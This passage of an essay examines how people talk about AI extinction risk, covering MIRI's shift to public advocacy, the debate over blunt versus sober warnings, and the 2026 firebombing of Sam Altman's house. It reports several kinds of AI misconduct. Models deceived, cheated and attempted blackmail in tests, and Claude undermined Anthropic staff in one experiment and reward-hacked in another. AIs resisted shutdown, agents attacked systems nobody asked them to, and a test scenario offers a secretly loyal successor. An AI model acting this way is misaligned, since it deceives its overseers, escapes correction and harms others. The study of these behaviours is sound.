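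### Whether desperate players take rash risks

Ladish expected readers to ask whether his framing encouraged crazy or violent plans. He said it did not, because most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". He was frustrated at having to add the warning, which he compared to telling people to stand up to bullies and then reminding them not to murder anyone.

One commenter thought this missed the problem. In many games the worst win is better than the best defeat, so a player can ignore every other consequence. In life, a drastic act that improves humanity's chances by two percentage points might justify a lot of pain, while one that improves them by 0.02 points might not. Someone whose only aim is to win will choose the second act if nothing better is available. Most crazy plans are bad, the commenter added, but that doesn't help if the plans with the best chance of working are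 crazy. This is a sound objection to using the slogan as a complete guide to action, because the slogan encourages people to look for chances of winning without weighing the harm that taking them may do.

Yudkowsky has since given a more specific answer about violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that attacking a company or a researcher would not save anyone, because others would buy the same chips and make the same discoveries slightly later. In his view, halting 5% of AI research would briefly delay everyone's death, not prevent 5% of the deaths. He writes that desperation does not change this, just as killing puppies would not cure a child's cancer, however certain the diagnosis. If he is right about how the industry works, such an attack would not improve the odds of survival.

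Joe_Collman expected Ladish's post to be good for a large majority of readers, but he still worried about the few who might disagree. It is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve alignment, so a handful of people could outweigh the rest. Ladish called this a legitimate concern. He took some comfort in the tendency of people drawn to destructive plans to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, since that attack killed more than a dozen people.

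Ladish's main reply was that the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than the danger of bad ones. He valued Yudkowsky's skill at finding flaws in proposals, but thought that constant talk of failure discouraged people from making any. A leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that such talk had hurt their motivation. He admitted that he did not know how large the effect was, and his critics did not know how many people his framing might push towards recklessness, so neither side could show which danger was greater.

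### Keeping mood separate from the odds

Some readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* suspected that the proposal was a way of avoiding grief. One preferred Yudkowsky's framing because it makes people face probable death while AGI is still some way off, so that they won't be panicking for the first time if survival depends on using an unexpected opportunity at the last moment. Another reader had gone through mourning and acceptance in 2017 and considered it important, but did not want to live in that mood while doing daily tasks. This reader thought many people would work better with Ladish's framing once they had absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings.

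Ladish was only somewhat confident that his framing would help people like him, and less confident that it should replace the dignity framing for everyone. He also said he had "detached" his "grimometer", a reference to older advice from Soares. Soares thought that many people carry an internal gauge, the grim-o-meter, and feel obliged to make it match the state of the world. They behave like a film detective who, while looking for a kidnapped child, grows grimmer with each piece of bad news and may relax only after the rescue.

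Soares thought it was a terrible plan for people to set their internal gauge of grimness by the state of the world. The gauge has perhaps seven to twelve settings, too few to represent billions of people and an enormous possible future. An accurate gauge might stay at maximum for a lifetime. If people rescaled it to follow ordinary ups and downs, distant events with no bearing on their lives would keep changing their mood. He recommended matching grimness to the work at hand, becoming more serious when it gets hard and relaxing when there is time to rest. A person could look at the terrible things in the world, feel determined to change them, and then enjoy a picnic.

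Soares's advice is less demanding than either of the other proposals. Yudkowsky wanted people to attach their feelings to a goal they could reach, and Ladish wanted them to keep their feelings on winning. Soares let them feel whatever helps with the task in front of them, so they don't have to assume anything unlikely to stay cheerful. Someone can put humanity's chances at 0.1%, plan accordingly and still be cheerful. Bensinger recommended the advice for some people, but noted that others do better trying to feel emotions that match reality, and thought that either habit could go too far.

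## Saying bluntly that AI could kill everyone

People sound the alarm about AI to get listeners to stop the catastrophe, which makes sense only if listeners can still act. Even someone resigned to failure may sound it. Less than a year after his post about dying with dignity, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training large new AI systems. He had not become an optimist, but by then he and his colleagues had begun to think that governments might act.

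### From research to public warnings

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. In December 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's latest research push had "largely failed".

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would put policy and communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon still thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, but the public conversation since ChatGPT's release had given MIRI "a glimmer of hope". Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and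 Hinton and Bengio had spoken out. At a US Senate forum, majority leader Chuck Schumer had opened by asking the guests for their P(doom) while senators and their staff took notes.

Bourgon wrote that political efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This resembles Ladish's advice to play to one's outs, and it explains how people can sincerely give a warning that they expect to fail.

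Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and did not expect much regulation within the next one to three years. In her view, government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the labs needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones.

Some readers of the announcement worried about what would happen if MIRI was wrong about alignment. One feared that if researchers made progress in the next few years, or merely seemed to, people whose message depended on alignment being hard would lose credibility on every other AI risk too. Another replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That rule is fair if the progress is real, but it works less well if the progress is an illusion, because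 the public would then stop listening to people who were right.

In May 2024, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy with the objective "Shut it Down". Its communications manager argued that political compromise would weaken most safety laws until they had no effect. The manager said politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

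Several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic, stay close to mainstream opinion and save up credibility. MIRI rejected this advice for three reasons. Many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. Audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. And MIRI was asking for such drastic measures that only the whole message would motivate anyone to take them.

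The first reason supports having a few blunt groups among many careful ones, so it would be weaker if everyone became blunt. The other two are predictions about audiences. Scott Alexander, reviewing MIRI's later book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, described these predictions as a bet that the public is tired of focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case clearly. MIRI accepted that it might lose invitations in the short term and acknowledged that the effect of its interviews and articles was hard to measure.

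### What the title of the book claims

The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares published it in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "It" in the title is artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

The book's title leaves out two conditions. The authors write, in a sentence quoted by the University of Texas ethics project Ethics Unwrapped, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares gave the same two conditions before answering yes. The authors make no exception for a careful company or a friendly government, because they think nobody knows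 how to build superintelligence safely. They don't want to rule it out forever, though. MIRI says in its strategy that it would be tragic if humanity never built such systems.

A person can believe the title and still have a moderate P(doom). The chance that superintelligence kills everyone is the chance that somebody builds it under these conditions, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Someone who is 95% sure of the title and thinks governments have a 50% chance of preventing anyone from building it should put the risk at 47.5%. If they give governments only a 10% chance, they should put it at 85.5%.

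The authors write that "the situation is not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still stop anyone from creating it. The publisher, Penguin, likewise says in its description of the book that it is not too late to change course. In 2022, Yudkowsky had told people to prepare for a surprise that nobody could foresee, whereas the book asks for action that governments could choose to take. Readers can share the authors' hope only if they think governments might cooperate, and they will see a need for it only if they accept the book's conditional claim, which remains in dispute. In the review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) judged that the book's argument depends on matters nobody has settled.

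### Soares's case for courage

MIRI had justified its bluntness partly by pointing to others' caution. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published a few months before the book, Soares (2025) went further and urged everyone who worries about AI to say what they believe, especially if they work in policy.

He first argues that listeners take cues from the speaker. They will treat the idea that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious and sensible concern.

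He then argued that speakers have no reason to be ashamed, because the central concern is simple and many respected people share it. The concern is that companies are trying to build machines smarter than any human with very little idea of what they are doing. Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers in the field all say the danger is real. Soares suggested asking dismissive people what they think they know that these experts don't.

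Finally, he thought that milder substitutes sound evasive. A person who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons is hiding their real reason for speaking, and people can often tell. The substitute also takes up time with an official that the speaker could have used to discuss the main problem. It may confuse the official or start an argument with someone who would have agreed about extinction. It also makes the speaker harder to believe when they return a year later to say that everyone is about to die.

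Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which he thought people could do politely. One of his examples is telling someone that AI is their most likely cause of death. Another is an AI developer admitting that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that they are doing it because they expect to do it better than others would. He considered it cowardly for someone who thinks the danger is substantial to say that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences are so large. A commenter added that people hear that argument about many things and have learned to ignore it.

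People can follow the advice without having a high estimate of the risk. One commenter who rejected the claim in the book's title still agreed that people should find the position they can defend without embarrassment, which for this commenter might be that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another noticed that in Soares's courageous examples the speaker mostly says what they think, while in the cowardly ones the speaker tells listeners what they ought to agree with.

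Soares supported his case with a story about a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger fear, that AI systems would improve themselves and wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

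He also described how he and Yudkowsky had collected endorsements for the book. Of the about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Celebrities they didn't know mostly didn't answer their messages. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately.

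The result of five out of seven surprised Soares. It shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt book about extinction, but not that bluntness persuades more people than caution, because nobody asked a similar group to endorse a milder book. The officials who agreed in private but said nothing in public suggest that agreeing openly is riskier for them than Soares's account of social cues implies.

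### Objections from people who prefer care

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that people should not seem ashamed of their views. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and they may not feel free to ask why anyone would believe the claim. He tries to state his concerns plainly while making clear which ones he expects people to find surprising. For example, he presents the claim that AI is a huge deal as easier to accept than the claim that an AI might want to take people's possessions.

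Soares replied that he did not want anyone to fake certainty or condescend. He was thinking of specialists who spend so long arguing about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they give a politician a vague answer, even though both camps think the race to superintelligence is reckless. One commenter doubted that this was the main cause of the vagueness and pointed to how many AI safety people work for AI companies.

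Shlegeris and Soares nearly agree, but the objection does weaken one part of the case for courage. Many experts think the danger is real, but far fewer think disaster is likely, as the median estimate of 5% in the survey by Grace and colleagues shows. A speaker can therefore honestly cite the Nobel laureates only to support the claim that the danger is real.

The longest argument was about SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause human extinction and to include rules strict enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law.

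Soares concluded that politicians had not understood what the bill was for. Senator Ted Cruz objected that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect large companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares thought this was natural, since people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports. He admitted that the evidence fitted both views. The two sides still disagree about whether politicians turned against regulation because they heard too much alarm, as Amodei has since argued, or too little.

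A critic in the comments asked whose vote a stronger bill would have changed, since the companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would have fought it even harder. Soares had no firm view on whether a stronger bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he warned that he might be misremembering in his own favor. He thought SB 1047 had done harm by implying that annual reports could deal with the problem.

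This is a disagreement about goals. An adviser who wants a law this year has good reason to leave out anything that would lose votes, and the critic thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. An adviser who thinks only a worldwide halt can save anyone will care less about a weak law than about whether politicians understand why they need a strong one. To test people who say they focus on biological weapons because they care about them, Soares asked whether they would still put that problem first if everyone already considered the race to superintelligence suicidal.

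The critic also thought attitudes in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had improved, not because of anything advocates said. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. He also credited experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided being shut down, and the people who had taken such results to politicians. Neither had a way to tell how much each cause had contributed.

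Another commenter, who put the risk nearer 25%, was cautious for a different reason. They could not honestly say that the race was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make the future much worse. They compared making that claim to Iranian leftists confidently arguing that the Shah's regime had to end without knowing what would replace it. Someone replied that people with such reservations often tell outsiders that stopping is naive without adding that they would stop if they safely could. The commenter admitted making that mistake and was now trying to include that point.

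### Severity and urgency

Alarmed advocates usually claim both that a catastrophe would be terrible and that it may come soon. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one person expected it to take 52. A researcher who expected AGI in a century could think it just as deadly but would have much less reason to give up alignment research for politics.

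The difference can be put in a simple model. Suppose campaigners can push for a policy now, with a chance *a* that it works, or spend a year improving it, which raises the chance to *b*. Let *h* be the chance that dangerous AI arrives during that year and makes the policy useless. Waiting is better if

(1 − *h*)*b* > *a*, which means *h* < 1 − *a*/*b*.

The number of lives at stake doesn't affect the comparison, because it would multiply both sides equally. If a year of work would raise the chance of success from 50% to 70%, the campaigners should wait unless *h*, the chance that AGI arrives during that year, is above about 29%. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a median of nine years implies a yearly chance of about 7%, so they should wait. A median of two years implies just over 29%, which slightly favours acting at once. The severity of a problem is a reason to spend more effort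 and money on it, but only urgency is a reason to act on a plan that isn't ready.

People who talk about extinction as an emergency can easily forget this distinction. The writer Michael Vassar has complained of a false choice between ignoring a problem and treating it as a crisis, in which people "panic, centralize power and remove accountability". The Iranian comparison illustrates a similar problem with irreversible choices, since a movement in a hurry may not ask what it is creating to replace the thing it stops.

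People in a hurry can also drop slow work too early. A commenter on MIRI's change of strategy estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein showed they didn't need it. The commenter thought alignment might likewise look hopeless until somebody found the right concepts, and feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would discourage people from looking.

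MIRI's proposals partly address these worries. If governments will not agree to a halt, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls they would need to stop dangerous AI projects if they later decided to. They can do this quickly without committing to a shutdown. The off switch doesn't fully answer Vassar, however, because a government able to stop AI development would have gained considerable central power.

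Urgent warnings also include a date. The official at Soares's dinner in late 2024 thought the danger could start within three years, or by late 2027. Many listeners will remember only the year, although a speaker who said "could" will not have been wrong if the danger hasn't started by then.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down, according to police cited in the Associated Press report *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

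State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with crimes including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. Federal prosecutors added charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July, a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Most of what is publicly known about the motive comes from the prosecution. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges that officers found the suspect with a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". The document allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and contained an admission that he had tried to kill Altman. According to the federal complaint, it also discussed "our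 impending extinction". In *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, Ticong (2026) reported that writings attributed to him had expressed growing fears about AI months earlier.

His lawyer, however, said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since a person in a psychotic state can act on an idea that many healthy people also hold. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout and who they thought might have been involved.

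Two days after the fire, police arrested two people near the house on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. Barr (2026) reported for ABC News, in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO*, that gunfire had struck Altman's home. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted the house. The incident is therefore poor evidence of a second attack, let alone one about AI.

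Campaign groups condemned the firebombing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme AI risks, said violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier. He had posted 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

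### Whether blunt talk leads to violence

Others blamed the attack on the idea that AI could end humanity. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* described the attack as the work of a movement's followers and counted the gunfire as a second attempt on Altman. Some critics said that anyone promoting the idea was contributing to violence and had to stop.

Some of them meant that violence follows logically from the belief. They argued that if Altman is helping to kill everyone, people who condemn an attack on him are either lying about their beliefs or too cowardly to act on them. Soares replied, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky's argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* supports that reply. He writes that others would carry on the work of anyone who was attacked, and that Google would replace even Demis Hassabis if he tried to close Google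 DeepMind.

Yudkowsky supports lawful force to restrict AI but opposes unlawful violence. He wants a treaty that places the specialised chips used for large AI systems under international supervision, backed by the threat of military force. In *TIME* he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics have cited the line as a call to violence ever since. Yudkowsky answers that lawful force is predictable and comes from a few known sources, so people can avoid it by following the rules. He adds that it could also apply everywhere, which matters because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California. He points out that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 built an international system to slow the spread of the weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

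Readers disputed parts of this. One thought Yudkowsky had the wrong attacker in mind. An attacker might hope to gain time by removing someone who is driving the race or, as another reader suggested, to frighten other executives into slowing down. The argument about replacement addresses the first hope but not the second. Yudkowsky's case against the second rests on the claim that movements that turn violent lose public sympathy and are less likely to reach their goals, at least in countries with functioning police.

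Commenters pointed to the American Revolution as a violent movement that won, and suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. One who had reviewed studies of protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but was less sure that violent ones backfire. The American Revolution is a weak comparison, because its leaders wanted to take over one country and had an army. An arsonist who wants to stop AI would have to frighten a worldwide industry, and would turn the governments that could regulate AI against the cause.

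The other version of the charge, which is harder to dismiss, is that alarming talk makes violence more likely whatever the speakers intend, because some listener will eventually draw the wrong conclusion. If the complaint is accurate, the suspect used the language of extinction to justify himself. But one case can't show whether another idea would have led him to attack somebody anyway, or how many frightened people PauseAI and similar groups have steered towards petitions. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, also notes that threats against American public figures of all kinds have become more common in recent years, which AI doesn't explain.

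A rule against alarming talk would apply to AI companies too. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that Altman himself once wrote of "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and asks whether he shouldn't have expected people to become upset, if not violent. It adds that people who believe they can control AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to attack them, but that OpenAI has lobbied against such laws, including SB 1047.

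Yudkowsky agrees that leaders of the movement must ask their supporters to behave, and says they do. But he thinks they should not stop describing the danger for fear that a disturbed person might react to it. If everyone kept quiet for that reason, he argues, humanity could die without having tried to save itself. This is persuasive, since the same rule would have prevented warnings about nuclear war, but it does not show that every way of giving the warning is equally safe.

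Mowshowitz tries to draw that line. He argues that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, and should feel free to state their P(doom). But he says they should stop calling AI developers evil or mass murderers, even if they think the words are accurate, and should not say that the labs brought an attack on themselves. A reader objected that cause and blame are hard to separate, because courts jail drunk drivers for deaths they never intended. Someone who accepts the warning may indeed blame the developers without prompting. But calling Altman a murderer gives an angry listener a man to hate, while the claim that any company's superintelligence would kill everyone implies that attacking him would be useless.

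## Speaking soberly and rejecting talk of doom

Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously think that alarm makes the risk harder to reduce. The most influential is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the kind of AI systems he warns about. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he tried to "jolt people awake" to the danger but also set rules for discussing it calmly.

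To convey the danger, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that a competent national security adviser would probably call this the most serious threat in a century, or possibly ever. He wanted people to discuss such a threat using evidence, to state their doubts and to make proposals that fit what they know.

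### Amodei's rules for talking about risk

Amodei's first rule is to avoid doomerism, a word he uses in two senses. The narrow sense is "believing doom is inevitable", which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The broad sense is "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". The two can occur separately, since a person can be calmly certain of extinction, or talk like a prophet while putting the risk at 20%. A high estimate of the risk does not by itself make someone a doomer in either sense. Amodei also objects to prophecies of salvation through AI, for the same reasons.

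He also asks people to acknowledge that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some of the dangers he describes may never appear. He says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

Finally, he wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". Laws can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risk, and he admits they may be right. He therefore supported laws that make large AI developers disclose their safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The disclosures would help show how serious the risks are, and legislators could pass stricter rules if the evidence justified them.

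These rules rest on a view of misalignment that lies between two extremes. Amodei rejects the idea that AI systems can't turn on people, because models have already deceived, cheated and attempted blackmail in tests. He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. In his view, people who make that claim mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. His more modest worry is that AI systems are unpredictable and that some of their strange behaviours may be both persistent and destructive. He thinks this justifies large costs to Anthropic but not yet drastic laws.

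Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that his timetable leaves no room for such gradual lawmaking, since he thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives within two years, a law delayed by a year may come too late, so waiting is worthwhile only if better evidence makes the law at least 41% more likely to work. Transparency might improve the law's chances that much, but only if legislators acted on the evidence as soon as they had it.

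### Whether alarm caused a backlash

Amodei argues for a sober tone mainly by pointing to recent history. It seemed to him that in 2023 and 2024, when worry about AI was at its peak, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used off-putting language and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He says this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue of AI risk polarised and deadlocked. By 2025 and 2026, AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

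He names none of these people and gives no example of a politician they put off. But the order of events fits his account, and others agree with parts of it. Morris (2026), in *VET*, also describes public discussion of AI as polarised, with exaggerated positions on several sides. One of the drafters of SB 1047 thought the bill failed because it was slightly too controversial. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls Amodei's account false in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, concedes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was a mistake, and that some proposed rules would have covered models that were too small.

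Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. He adds that the warnings were bound to lose credibility over time, because people treat still being alive as proof that the danger was overblown.

Amodei's own essay supports the explanation about money. He writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that even the simplest restrictions are therefore hard to enact. One of his examples is export controls on advanced chips, which American policymakers have largely rejected. A politician can support those controls to keep ahead of China without believing that AI could cause extinction, so alarm about extinction does not easily explain why they failed.

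In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he gave another reason. Judged only by what it could do at the time, AI looked like a mundane technology, comparable to a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, and it was hard to convince most policymakers that it needed regulating. On this account, the warnings left politicians unimpressed rather than repelled. The United States also changed presidents in January 2025, which could have shifted policy regardless of what anyone had said about AI.

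Public opinion stayed steady while politicians' views shifted. About half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Pew figures in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that the public is worried and that the change was among policymakers.

By August 2026, Amodei himself faced the charge that his warnings had turned people against AI. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports his reply that ordinary people have distrusted companies and governments for decades, and that honesty about the risks is no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and may be better. This is consistent with his January argument, which was about sensational warnings. But he attributed one hostile reaction to the tone of the messages and another to the listeners' existing distrust, without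 saying how to tell which cause is at work.

If alarm had caused the gridlock, more alarm should have made it worse, and events in September 2026 offered a rough test of this. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" both popular discussion and policy debates.

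In a PBS NewsHour interview carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said Coxon's warning got attention because it was so severe, because Coxon was leaving the industry and because it followed several incidents of AI systems hacking companies. A blunt warning from a credible insider, just after a visible failure, brought AI safety more political attention. A backlash could still follow, and by Sinha's count such waves of concern have come at least once a year since 2023. Enthusiasm for the race also remained, with Donald Trump telling the United Nations that month that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Still, it is hard to believe that a few overheated social media accounts had settled the politics of AI safety if two events could shift them within weeks. Alarm may have contributed to the political turn of 2025, but there is better evidence that money and how dangerous AI looked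 at the time had an effect.

### When believing in doom makes it likelier

Amodei describes belief in inevitable doom as both false and self-fulfilling. In the same way, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail is false until enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Amodei's description is right only if the belief makes people try less and the lost effort would have helped.

Suppose 1,000 people are working to prevent a catastrophe, and together they raise humanity's chance of survival from 30% to 50%, each contributing equally. If 200 of them decide the cause is hopeless and quit, the chance falls to 46%. They were wrong to despair, and doom is still not inevitable after they quit. Their belief fulfilled itself only in the weak sense that it made catastrophe four percentage points more likely.

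The argument that believing in doom makes it more likely fails if the belief does not reduce effort. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI thought success very unlikely but kept working. The belief can even increase effort when the predicted doom depends on what people do. Someone who is certain that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone has a strong reason to stop anyone from building it, and if they succeed, the prediction will have helped prevent the disaster.

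It also does not apply where effort makes no difference. If a particular alignment method can't work on a superintelligence, confidence in it will not help. And some of the effort that belief in doom prevents would have done harm. An engineer who turns down a job making AI models more capable because of that belief may have slightly reduced the risk.

Amodei's objection is therefore a good one against people who think catastrophe is inevitable. It does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which they ask governments to act.

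MIRI's Bensinger made the same charge against Amodei, who had written in the same essay that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. Bensinger thought that dismissing an agreement between the United States and China was a much more classic case of a belief that could be self-fulfilling.

He has a point, because each government's willingness to hold back depends on whether it expects the other to do so, and if both are sure that no deal is possible, neither will offer one. Pessimism about a deal is more like the bank run than pessimism about alignment is, since people's expectations don't change how difficult a technical problem is. But Amodei also saw no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Optimism alone can't solve that, because governments would need enforcement however much they trusted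 each other at the start.

### What AI models learn from stories about hostile AI

Talk of doom might also help cause what it predicts by influencing AI systems. Language models learn from human writing, including many stories in which AIs rebel. Amodei suggests that a model might form expectations about its own behaviour from those stories and act on those expectations.

He describes two experiments at Anthropic that make this more plausible. In one, researchers gave the company's model, Claude, training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined Anthropic employees who gave it instructions. In the other, they told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it able to. It cheated, decided it must be a "bad person" and began behaving badly in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it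 helped them understand the tasks.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of whether writing about AI has this effect. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and the models differed only in the material about AI:

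- The baseline model read ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the text.
- Two further models read the ordinary text plus invented documents, amounting to about 1% of the total, in the form of research papers, news articles, stories and so on. In one model's documents AIs misbehaved when the stakes were high, and in the other's they behaved well.

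The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and had it choose between a safe action and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. About two thirds of the scenarios came from articles and similar material on AI safety, and the invented documents described situations like these. The rest came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no matching documents for them, to test whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations.

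| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to lead models to make worse choices. But the filter removed neutral discussion of AI and evil robots along with warnings from safety researchers, so the result doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from the warnings. Adding stories of misbehaviour had a small effect on the matching scenarios and none on the others. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% is hard to read as a settled preference for misbehaving. The stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect.

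Before releasing a model, companies train it further to be helpful and safe, and Tice and colleagues did the same. When also instructed to behave well, the model trained on texts about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time in the article scenarios, against 34% for the baseline model. The model trained on texts about misbehaving AIs also did better than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, though they also found that some ways of adding such texts did lasting harm.

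These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a frontier model acting in the world could behave differently. If the results carry over, AI companies have more reason to act on them than people who warn about AI do. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training produced most of the benefit, and good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. A researcher who kept quiet to protect future models would deprive the public of a warning to avoid an effect that developers can apparently outweigh by adding better stories.

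### The charge that the essay caricatures its opponents

Mowshowitz thought much of Amodei's essay was good, especially for readers new to the subject. He agreed that interventions should be as narrow as possible, as long as they are sufficient. But he called Amodei's portrayal of people more worried than himself a strawman, and "doomerism" a slur that lets people avoid answering an argument. He summarized the essay as warning that AI might kill everyone, while also warning against saying so too plainly or proposing anything too burdensome.

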